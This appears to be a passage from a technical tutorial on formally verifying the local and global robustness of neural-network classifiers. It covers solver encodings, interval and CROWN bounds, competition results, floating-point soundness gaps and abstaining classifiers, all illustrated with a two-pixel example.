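A solver takes a list of conditions and looks for values that satisfy all of them. For the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.6) and an L-infinity radius of 0.3, the conditions for a failure are

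$$0.5 \le x'_1 \le 1, \qquad 0.3 \le x'_2 \le 0.9, \qquad 3x'_1 + x'_2 - 2 \le 0.$$

The first pixel stops at 1 because 1 is full brightness. The image (0.5, 0.3) satisfies all three conditions, with a score of −0.2, so the property is false. At radius 0.2, the first pixel lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The score is lowest at (0.6, 0.4), where it is 0.2. Because the score stays above zero, no image in the ball satisfies all three conditions. This proves that the classifier labels every image in the ball "bright".

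A neural network needs many more conditions. In the networks that Katz and colleagues study, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z). Each weighted sum is a linear equation, and each ReLU adds a choice between two cases: either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. The negated property becomes a list of alternatives, one for each rival label, so for a digit classifier the solver has to rule out all nine rivals.

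L-infinity and L1 balls fit this format, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). An L2 ball involves squares, so it needs a different solver or an approximation.

Katz and colleagues assign a label only if its score is strictly the highest, so an image on the decision boundary, where the top scores tie, has no label. If a ball touches the boundary without crossing it, the network violates their definition there, but their encoding finds no failure because it checks only whether a different label has strictly the highest score. Counting a tie as a failure, as the condition "≤ 0" does above, avoids this mismatch.

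### Attacks, incomplete verifiers and complete verifiers

An attack such as PGD searches the ball for a failure but does not check every point. Anyone can confirm a failure the attack finds by running the classifier on that image. If the attack finds none, the property may still be false.

A verifier analyzes the whole ball at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Completeness alone is of little use. They point out that an attack that answers "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because it never rejects a robust classifier. In practice, "complete verifier" means one that is both sound and complete.

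| Checker | Can refute | Can prove | Outcome that settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | yes | no | no failure found |
| Incomplete verifier | not by itself | yes | "unknown" |
| Complete verifier | yes | yes | time runs out |

Most tools run a quick attack first, then a fast incomplete method, and start the slow complete search only if neither is conclusive.

### How a true property can end in "unknown"

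The cheapest incomplete method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a weighted sum lie between l and u, the sum's limits are

$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b,$$

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones and b the constants. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

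These limits are correct but can be much too wide. Suppose a network has two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x₁), and its score is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.1, \qquad 0.6 \le x_1 \le 1.0.$$

The score is always 0.1, so the label never changes. Interval propagation puts each unit between 0.6 and 1.0 but ignores that the two are always equal. It therefore allows the first to be 0.6 while the second is 1.0, and puts the score between −0.3 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so the verdict is "unknown".

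One remedy is to split the ball into pieces and check each one. If x₁ varies only over a range of width w, the lower limit on the score is 0.1 − w. With two equal pieces the limit is −0.1 on each, and with four it is 0. With eight pieces, each of width 0.05, the limit is 0.05, which is positive and so proves the property.

A better remedy is to keep each unit's value as a formula in terms of the input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how a method called CROWN does this. Here x₁ is always positive, so both units equal x₁. They cancel, and the score is exactly 0.1.

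The formulas are no longer exact when a ReLU can be in either case. Suppose both units compute ReLU(x₁ − 0.8) instead. With z = x₁ − 0.8, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, CROWN encloses the bent curve between two straight lines:

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; 0.5z + 0.1.$$

The slope λ can be anything from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second gives a lower limit of (λ − 0.5)z on the score. The best choice, λ = 0.5, makes this limit 0, which is better than the −0.1 from intervals but doesn't rule out a tie. Splitting the ReLU into its two cases does rule out a tie. If z ≥ 0 both units output z, and if z ≤ 0 both output 0, so the score is 0.1 either way.

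### The cost of a definite answer

Complete verifiers rely on such splits. Once every ReLU is in a known case, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy to solve. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Most of these combinations never arise inside a small ball, because many units stay in one case throughout it. The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) sets the ReLU conditions aside, works on the linear part, and uses the limits it derives to determine which units cannot switch, so only the others may need to be split into separate cases. More units can switch in a larger ball, so the check usually takes longer.

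No known method verifies every network quickly. Katz and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed failure is easy to check, but an efficient method for finding one whenever it exists would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks, so a fast verifier for every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the resulting tradeoff between complete verifiers, which become slow on deep networks, and incomplete ones, which fail to prove more of the properties that are true.

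### Finding the maximum safe radius

Each run of a checker determines whether the classifier keeps its label throughout a ball of one radius. Katz and colleagues note that a binary search over radii can find the maximum safe radius to any desired precision. This works because a classifier that keeps its label throughout a ball also keeps it throughout every smaller ball around the same image.

In the running example, the property holds at radius 0.2 and fails at 0.3. The midpoint is 0.25, where the ball contains (0.55, 0.35), which has a score of 0. This tie counts as a failure, so the search continues between 0.2 and 0.25 and proves the property at 0.225. Ten such steps narrow the original gap of 0.1 to about 0.0001, close to the true threshold of 0.25. This classifier has no largest safe radius, since every radius below 0.25 is safe but 0.25 is not.

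Methods that cannot compute the maximum safe radius exactly can still bound it. A successful attack at 0.3 shows that the radius is below 0.3, and a proof of robustness at 0.2 from an incomplete verifier shows that it is at least 0.2. Huang and colleagues call such a result an anytime approximate guarantee if both bounds keep improving until they meet. If the search stops early, a report should give both bounds, because the lower bound alone may reflect the verifier's weakness rather than the network's.

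A larger maximum safe radius isn't always better, since people label this image differently just beyond 0.20. The radius describes only one image, though researchers sometimes average such radii over a data set.

### Limiting the change in confidence

Because even a good classifier has to change its answer near a decision boundary, Katz and colleagues propose a variant that limits how far the scores may move. It uses C(x, ℓ) for the score of label ℓ at x:

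$$\forall x: \quad \lVert x-x_0\rVert \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lvert C(x,\ell)-C(x_0,\ell)\rvert < \varepsilon \;\text{ for every label } \ell.$$

Here ε limits the change in score, and δ is still the radius. The solver searches the ball for an image where some score changes by at least ε. Katz and colleagues also define a global version that compares all pairs of nearby inputs, but the local version is easier to check because x₀ is fixed.

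They consider the variant superior to the label version, but it checks how much the scores change rather than whether the label does. Within an L-infinity radius of 0.2, the score of "bright" can change by up to 0.8 at both (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6). With ε = 0.9, the classifier therefore passes at both images, although its label changes in the ball around (0.6, 0.6). With ε = 0.7, it fails at both, although its label never changes in the ball around (0.8, 0.6). Passing guarantees that the label stays the same only if the highest score at x₀ exceeds every other by at least 2ε. The right ε also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying them all by ten changes no label but makes every score change ten times as large.

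Katz and colleagues tested this variant on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. They took one network and five inputs, set δ to 0.018 and tried three values of ε. At four of the inputs, each proof took between 7 and 25 minutes without parallel computing.

At the remaining input, the solver refuted the property in 5 seconds for ε = 0.01 and in about two hours for ε = 0.02. It proved the property for ε = 0.03 after 10.6 hours, or 2.5 hours on five machines. At this input, checks were slowest near the value of ε where the property changes from false to true.

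### What size of network verifiers can handle now

In 2017, Reluplex could check local robustness for networks with several hundred units. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the progress since then in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, splits the problem into cases, applies CROWN's straight-line bounds to each, and runs thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

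| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions the winner answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers, for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Each ACAS Xu question had a time limit of 116 seconds, though some had originally taken days to answer. These questions concern safety properties rather than the robustness variant above.

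The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's units have little room to switch on or off. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, and their questions allow changes of only 1/255, yet the winner failed to resolve more than a third of them. Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to approximate with straight lines.

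The benchmark designers also removed many easy questions, so the table probably understates how often verifiers succeed on ordinary test images. The designers of another benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, all trained to make proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier left 5% of the questions undecided overall and 14.3% for one CIFAR-10 network. That network has a certified accuracy of 60.3% at a radius of 2/255, so its true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%.

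Verification time adds up over a test set. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reduced the average total from 13 hours to 5 by verifying sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in groups. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before verification begins. Storing the weights in parts on two processors reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

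### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers can have bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

False proofs are harder to expose than false counterexamples. The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties were true, compared with 123 for the winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed images on which they could find an adversarial example, so a tool that always answered "robust" would look perfect. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on two other benchmarks, so its result is weak evidence that verifiers can handle these transformers. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is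 to have tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proofs about a different computation

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property that the deployed network lacks, because most proofs concern a network that calculates with real numbers, while a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision the answer is 1. Changing the order can also change the result, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

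Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in real-number arithmetic while the deployed network produces an output outside those bounds. They then built MNIST networks designed to react to such differences. One classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in one number format and 0.11% in another. Every verifier they tested missed the bad behaviour of at least two of the networks.

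These networks were sabotaged, so the result matters most when a buyer doesn't trust the supplier. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores very little and can change a verdict only if the winning label leads by a tiny amount. At radius 0.2, the two-pixel classifier's score stays at least 0.2 above zero, far more than any rounding error. At radius 0.2499999, the margin is 0.0000004, about the size of a single-precision rounding error.

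Calculating a proof more precisely doesn't help if the deployed network still rounds. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds cover the deployed result if the deployment always performs the same operations in the same order, and the verifier uses the deployment's order, precision and rounding. Fixing these details before verification is therefore worthwhile.

Counterexamples near the boundary have the same problem. The competition now recalculates every proposed counterexample in a fixed software environment, and the input must lie exactly inside the permitted region. If the output condition holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

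### A certificate belongs to one trained network

A value called the seed determines the random numbers that a network's training begins with. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each one when its accuracy reached 99.4%. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove each network's local robustness at the same 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

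At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the images as robust, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 points. On a second task, detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness reached 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements range from about 2 to 10 points and come without confidence intervals. Their conclusion that such improvements are unconvincing goes too far, because their own networks had only ordinary training and they used a radius of 0.007, far below the customary 0.3. Networks trained for certification may vary much less. Some of the variation may also come from how easily the verifier can handle each network, since a time-out counts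 as a failure.

The experiment is still good evidence that a certificate doesn't carry over to a retrained network, even one with the same design, data and accuracy. Le and Cao also object to choosing the seed with the best certified result. They are right when the result is used to support a claim about a training method, but the choice is legitimate for a product, because the proofs for the chosen network are valid regardless of the other networks' results. But the chosen network's advantage may not extend to new images. On the Mars task, the correlation between the networks' results on two halves of the test images was as low as 0.31, compared with at least 0.97 on MNIST.

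### Robust and wrong

A correct robustness proof about the right network can also hold where the network's prediction is wrong. The two-pixel classifier gives the image (0.9, 0.05) a score of 0.75 and calls it "bright", but people call it dark because its total brightness is 0.95. Within an L-infinity radius of 0.02, the score stays at or above 0.67 and the total at or below 0.99, so the classifier is provably robust under the prediction-change version even though it mislabels every image in the ball.

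Checking the label of the original image prevents this error, but a proof at radius 0.22 around (0.8, 0.6) would still cover (0.58, 0.38), which people call dark.

### What to report

Someone else can check a local result only if the report specifies:

- the exact network, including its weights, number format, software and hardware
- the image, its true label and any rescaling before the network receives it
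- the version of the predicate and the rule for ties
- the norm, the radius and the permitted range of pixel values
- the checker, its version and its time limit
- the verdict, with the smallest lead for a proof or the image itself for a counterexample
- the evidence that people would give every image in the ball the same label

Rescaling is easy to overlook. If a program doubles all pixel values before they reach the network, a radius of 0.1 at the network's input is 0.05 on the original scale.

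A report on a set of images should count proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases separately. A claim about a training method also needs results from several random seeds. The natural reference for terms is ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, the international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

For the running example, a sufficient statement would be: "The classifier with score 3x₁ + x₂ − 2, calculated in exact arithmetic, gives the correct label 'bright' to the image (0.8, 0.6) and to every image within an L-infinity distance of 0.2 whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Direct calculation shows that the lowest score among these images is 0.2, and a score of 0 would count as a failure. Each image has a total brightness of at least 1, so people would also call it bright."

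## Global robustness as a statement about all inputs

A local proof covers one ball, and most images a deployed classifier receives lie outside every ball anyone has checked. Checking more balls does not help much. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 spans a fifth of each pixel's range, so 25 balls cover every possible two-pixel image. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so covering every possible one would take 5^784 balls, about 10^548. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, conclude that no practical set of local checks can cover the inputs of an image classifier.

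Katz and colleagues also mention the inconvenience of needing a separate radius for each local check, since an image near a decision boundary cannot have a large one. A global requirement uses the same parameters for every input in a region, which may be the whole input space.

### Why every close pair cannot share a label

The obvious global requirement is that any two inputs within distance ε of each other get the same label. If F(x) is the classifier's label for x, this means

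$$\forall x_1, x_2: \quad \lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2).$$

*Boosting the Robustness Verification of DNN by Identifying the Achilles's Heel* (2018) uses this definition and calls it almost impossible to meet, because most networks have adversarial examples. But on a connected input space, every classifier that uses at least two labels violates the requirement, however good it is.

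To see why, take two images with different labels and walk from one to the other in steps no longer than ε. If every step preserved the label, the first and last images would have the same label, which they don't. So at least one step joins two close images with different labels. In the running example, six steps of L-infinity size 0.1 lead from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.2). The scores along the way are

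$$1.00,\quad 0.63,\quad 0.27,\quad -0.10,\quad -0.47,\quad -0.83,\quad -1.20,$$

and the label changes between the third image, (0.6, 0.467), and the fourth, (0.5, 0.4). A smaller ε only means more steps. The human oracle fails too, since it calls some images bright and others dark.

Storing images in 8 bits makes no difference if ε is at least 1/255, because the walk can change one pixel by 1/255 at a time. If ε is smaller, no two different images are within ε of each other, so every classifier meets the requirement.

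*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* proves the impossibility for both continuous and discrete inputs. In its example, a classifier with one input is trained on five numbers and learns a boundary at about 0.6946, so the training example 0.7 is robust only up to a radius of about 0.0054. The paper also argues that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be, and that certification is futile. This is too strong, because the two-pixel classifier does keep its label within 0.2 of (0.8, 0.6), regardless of how it behaves around (0.6, 0.467). The argument does show that such local proofs don't establish that a classifier is robust everywhere.

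The impossibility also depends on having a chain of inputs, each within ε of the next, that leads from one label to the other. Suppose a device produces only images whose two pixels are both at most 0.3 or both at least 0.7. Images in the lower group all score −0.8 or less, and images in the upper group all score 0.8 or more. The groups are 0.4 apart in L-infinity, so the two-pixel classifier satisfies the same-label requirement for every ε below 0.4. In most applications, however, nobody can guarantee such a gap.

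Using the oracle's labels doesn't solve the problem either. If the error-region definition must hold around every input, the classifier must be right about every input. The requirement is then perfect accuracy, whatever the radius.

### Limiting how far the scores may move

Katz and colleagues compare scores instead of labels. They write δ for the radius and ε for the permitted change in score, but here ε remains the radius and β is the permitted change. For an input region D, and with C(x, ℓ) as the score of label ℓ, the requirement is

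$$\forall x_1, x_2 \in D: \quad \lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \lvert C(x_1,\ell) - C(x_2,\ell)\rvert < \beta \;\text{ for every label } \ell.$$

This condition extends their limit on confidence changes around one input to all inputs. It rules out sudden jumps in the scores but lets the label change where two scores are close.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) object in *Global Robustness Verification Networks* to the definition that Katz and colleagues first proposed in *Reluplex*. They argue that inputs near the classification boundary cannot satisfy it and that "no network can satisfy this definition". The two-pixel classifier is a counterexample. An L-infinity change of 0.1 alters the score of "bright" by at most 0.4 and leaves "dark" at 0, so the classifier meets the requirement everywhere for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5. The two inputs on the walk that get different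 labels have "bright" scores of 0.27 and −0.10, a difference of 0.37, which is less than β.

The same holds for any ReLU network on a bounded region. Its scores cannot change faster than some finite rate K per unit of distance, so the network meets the requirement whenever β exceeds Kε. Sun and colleagues' objection is correct for the same-label definition but not for this one.

Some values of β are still impossible to satisfy. The score falls by 2.2 over the six steps of the walk, so at least one step must change it by at least 2.2/6 ≈ 0.367. Any classifier with the same scores at both ends of the walk would therefore fail for β = 0.3, however smoothly the score changed in between.

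*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* raises a better objection, that two inputs can have similar scores but different labels. As in its local form, the requirement guarantees a stable label only where the highest score leads every other by at least 2β. A classifier's label depends on which score is highest, and limiting how much the scores change controls that only indirectly. The requirement is a more natural choice for a network whose output is a quantity. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of an adaptive cruise control, whose actions should not change drastically between similar situations.

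The definition is also easy to satisfy trivially. A classifier with constant scores passes for every β, and any other classifier passes if its scores are divided by a large enough number. A value of β is therefore meaningless unless it is reported with the usual size of the scores and of the top score's lead over the others.

Sun and colleagues instead propose dividing the input space into regions that get the same label and looking for suspicious ones, such as small isolated patches and thin protrusions. This requires a special network design, which reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98% for ordinary networks of the same size. The user has to decide how small or thin a region must be to count as suspicious. The method also estimates the regions' sizes from random samples, so its result is not a proof in the sense of the other definitions.

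### Letting the classifier decline to answer

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the comparison of labels but give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, meaning "no answer". Tramèr and colleagues used the same symbol for inputs that the oracle considers meaningless, but here it describes the classifier's own refusal. The requirement becomes

$$\forall x_1, x_2: \quad \lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2) \;\text{ or }\; F(x_1) = \bot \;\text{ or }\; F(x_2) = \bot.$$

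The classifier can now give bright and dark images different answers, as long as every path between them crosses a strip of images where it abstains, too wide to cross in a single step of length ε.

Leino and colleagues also show how to build such a classifier from an ordinary network. They need a Lipschitz bound $K_i$ for each label i, which is a limit on how much the score $y_i$ can change per unit of distance. If j is the label with the highest score at x, they compute

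$$y_\bot = \max_{i \neq j}\,\big\{\,y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

and let the classifier answer j only if $y_j$ is greater than $y_\bot$. Within distance ε of x, the score of j can fall by at most $K_j\varepsilon$ and the score of a rival i can rise by at most $K_i\varepsilon$. A lead larger than the sum of the two cannot disappear, so whenever the new classifier answers, the original network is locally robust at x with radius ε.

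The main theorem is that a classifier built this way with radius ε/2 is globally robust with radius ε. Suppose two inputs within ε of each other got different labels. The original network would then be locally robust at both with radius ε/2. The point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of each, so the network would have to give it both labels, which is impossible.

In the running example with ε = 0.1 in L-infinity, the construction uses a radius of 0.05. The score of "bright" changes by at most 4 per unit of distance and the score of "dark" never changes, so the necessary lead is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The classifier should answer "bright" if the score is above 0.2, "dark" if it is below −0.2, and otherwise give no answer (⊥). Any input answered "bright" then scores more than 0.4 above any input answered "dark", while changing an input by 0.1 can move its score by at most 0.4. On the six-step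 walk, the answers are "bright" three times, then ⊥, then "dark" three times. The unanswered strip covers about 13% of possible two-pixel images.

This requirement doesn't conflict with the oracle as the same-label requirement does. A classifier that adds the two pixels, as people do, and abstains when the total is between 0.9 and 1.1 meets it for ε = 0.1 and is never wrong. But a classifier can also meet the requirement and be wrong. For example, even with the extra output, the original two-pixel classifier labels the dark image (0.9, 0.05) as bright.

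The requirement also allows a small change to turn an answer into a refusal. The image (0.6, 0.467) has a score of 0.267 and is classified as "bright", but lowering both pixels by 0.02 reduces the score to 0.187, and the classifier refuses. An attacker therefore cannot turn one answer into another with a change of at most ε, but can still cause refusals. A refusal matters less in a photo archive, where the image can wait for a person to check it, than in a car, which has to act immediately.

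A classifier that never answers satisfies the definition, so Leino and colleagues measure the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and with certified robustness. They reached 63% on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58. They prove that a classifier that answers only when it has this certificate is globally robust at twice that radius, 3.16. This is close to the limit of what the data allow, because MNIST contains a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart. No classifier could answer both correctly at a global radius of 3.21 or more.

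### Finding a useful Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz bound is harder to get from the weights of a neural network than it is for two pixels. Leino and colleagues calculate the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the L2 distance between two inputs, then multiply these factors. If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. The true limit may be much lower, because the next layer may shrink the direction that the first stretches most.

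Ordinary networks have such large bounds that this classifier would almost always return ⊥. The solution is to include the bound in training, with ⊥ treated as an extra label that is never correct. This penalizes the network whenever its lead is too small for a certificate, which discourages unnecessary steepness. Once training ends, the bound is a fixed number, so checking a new input takes almost no computation beyond running the network.

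A single bound for the whole input space may be looser than necessary near the inputs that matter, since the scores may change more slowly there. But Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs that a classifier can certify with separate local bounds, some other classifier gives the same answers and can certify them with one global bound. They acknowledge that training may not find that classifier.

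### Asking for stability only where the classifier is confident

Many classifiers already report a confidence, and it is usually low near a decision boundary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use this to exclude the boundary from the requirement. Their confidence is the largest of the probabilities that the softmax function produces from the scores:

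$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}.$$

For a threshold τ, they require that

$$\forall x_1, x_2: \quad \lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{conf}(x_1) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2).$$

Only confident answers must stay the same under every change of size ε. In the running example, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a confidence of 0.599, so an answer with a confidence of 0.6 or more has a score above 0.4. With ε = 0.1, no permitted change can bring such a score down to zero, so the classifier meets the requirement for τ = 0.6.

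In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) consider this definition too strict for some uses. They describe a network that classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence and, after a tiny change, as a cat with 60% confidence. If the system discards every answer below 80% confidence, nobody will act on the "cat" label. Their weaker version, which they call symmetric, requires the two inputs to get the same label only if the network's confidence is above τ for both. The original version is asymmetric because it sets this condition on only one of the inputs.

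For example, the image (0.6, 0.5) has a score of 0.3, so the classifier calls it bright with a confidence of 0.574. Lowering both pixels by 0.1 gives (0.5, 0.4), which the classifier calls dark with a confidence of 0.525. At τ = 0.55, this pair violates the asymmetric version, but the classifier satisfies the symmetric version for all inputs.

The symmetric version is equivalent to Leino and colleagues' definition for a system that gives no answer whenever its confidence is τ or less. In the example, the numbers also match, because a confidence of 0.55 corresponds to a score of about 0.2. A symmetric guarantee is therefore useful only if the deployed system discards unconfident answers. If it acts on every label, a change of 0.1 can still make it treat (0.6, 0.5) as dark.

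Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define confidence as the lead of the winning score over the next highest. They then look for the smallest lead that guarantees a stable label, rather than checking a threshold chosen in advance. For the two-pixel classifier and ε = 0.1, any lead above 0.4 is enough. Their definition also covers changes such as shifts, rotations and blackened patches, and it can permit some errors but not others. For example, a designer might accept a dog being misclassified as a cat but not as a truck.

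A classifier can satisfy any of these versions without the guarantee covering a single input. Dividing the two-pixel classifier's scores by ten leaves every label the same, but the scores then range only from −0.2 to 0.2, and no image reaches a confidence above 0.55. At τ = 0.6 the classifier then satisfies both softmax versions for any radius, because no image reaches the threshold. Multiplying the scores by ten has the opposite effect, because it makes the classifier very confident right beside the boundary. A report should therefore include the share of real inputs whose confidence exceeds the threshold. A guarantee that covers only 5% of a hospital's scans is of little use to the hospital, however large the radius.

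### What verifiers can prove about pairs

A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of images, rather than the single image that suffices for local robustness. Computer scientists call global robustness a 2-safety property because a violation consists of two runs of the same program. Katz and colleagues check it by giving the solver two copies of the network, one for each input, and asking for two close inputs whose scores differ by at least β.

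A global check uses two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. It also loses the main advantage of a local check, because far more ReLUs can switch when the input can be anything. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could check global robustness only for networks with a few dozen units.

Dividing the input region into parts and testing each one separately, as Katz and colleagues suggest, also requires more care. Cutting the two-pixel square at x₁ = 0.5 puts the close images (0.48, 0.5) and (0.52, 0.5) in different halves. The first is dark and the second is bright, but neither test compares them. The parts have to overlap by at least ε so that each close pair lies within at least one part.

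Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen express the search as an optimisation problem of finding the largest lead an input can have while some permitted change still alters its label. Their program keeps lower and upper bounds on this value, so it gives a useful answer even if it runs out of time. After three hours, the bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an existing verifier.

In one experiment, researchers blackened a 3 × 3 square in the centre of an MNIST digit and looked for the highest confidence with which a network could classify the original as a 2 and still classify the altered image as a 3. Their program found the exact value within three hours. Estimates from sampled images were too low by a factor of three, so anyone who used them to set a confidence threshold would have trusted many classifications that the black square could change.

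### Following the difference between two runs

The verifier of Athavale and colleagues (2024) handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The 2026 work on differential zonotopes handles much larger networks by tracking the difference between the two runs directly. The two-pixel classifier shows why this helps. Its score ranges from −2 to 2 over all possible images, so a verifier that bounds each run separately and then subtracts can conclude only that two scores differ by at most 4. A verifier that tracks the difference starts with at most 0.1 in each pixel and concludes that the scores differ by at most 3 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.

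A zonotope is the set of points that can be reached from a centre by limited moves along fixed directions. To describe two pixel values that differ by at most 0.1, Athavale and colleagues (2026) start both values at 0.5, move them together by up to 0.45 either way, and then move each separately by up to 0.05. This covers every pair of values between 0 and 1 that are at most 0.1 apart, and no others. The method tracks both inputs and their difference through the network, and splits the set further if the result is too imprecise.

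Their tool, TwoSafe, had a two-hour limit for each question. They tested confidence thresholds from 0.6 upwards, and the table gives the lowest one at which TwoSafe proved each version.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6, in 1.5 seconds | 0.6, in 2 seconds |
| Particle types at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9, in 0.7 seconds | 0.8, in 58 seconds |
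| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7, in 1.9 hours | 0.6, in 1.9 hours |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6, in 1.4 seconds | 0.6, in 11 seconds |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99, in 2.5 seconds | 0.9, in 11 seconds |

The largest network was among the easiest to verify, probably because its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to help verifiers. ACAS Xu needed 168,798 splits for the symmetric version at a threshold of 0.6. Its proof covers only a box in which three of the five inputs vary within narrow ranges. The tool found no input in that box that reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply to any input. It did find such inputs for the other networks.

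The radii are small. Each sensor value in the activity network ranges from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.01 is 1/200 of the range, which is comparable to slightly more than one step of an 8-bit pixel. With that radius and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a counterexample even to the symmetric version.

Fukuda and colleagues (August 2026) check the kind of requirement that Katz and colleagues proposed, one output at a time. Their tool, SABRE, first tries a fast approximate method and then splits the problem into cases. Most verifiers split by whether a ReLU is on or off, but SABRE splits by which of the two runs has the larger value going into the ReLU. Once the sign of the difference between those two values is known, the difference after the ReLU must lie between zero and the difference before it.

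| Benchmark | Units | Time limit per question | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 7 minutes | 109 of 230 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 1,034 | 10 minutes | 85 of 156 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 9,518 | 10 minutes | 50 of 156 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 33 of 158 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 42 of 117 |

Together, the fast method and the splitting settled 319 of 817 questions (39%). The new way of splitting was sometimes worse than the usual way. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1/256, it settled 5 questions that the fast method had left open, while the usual way settled 16. At 3/256, it settled 8 and the usual way settled 4.

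These networks are much larger than the ones in the zonotope study, but their image results are global only within small boxes. Each check covers pairs of images inside a box around one given image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256. A proof for such a box says more than a local proof about how the scores behave inside it, but images outside the checked boxes remain unverified. Apart from the one for ACAS Xu, the zonotope proofs cover whole input ranges, but the largest of those networks has only 500 ReLUs. Leino and colleagues' classifiers can be much larger because they are globally robust by construction and need no search over pairs. Leino and colleagues trained such classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.
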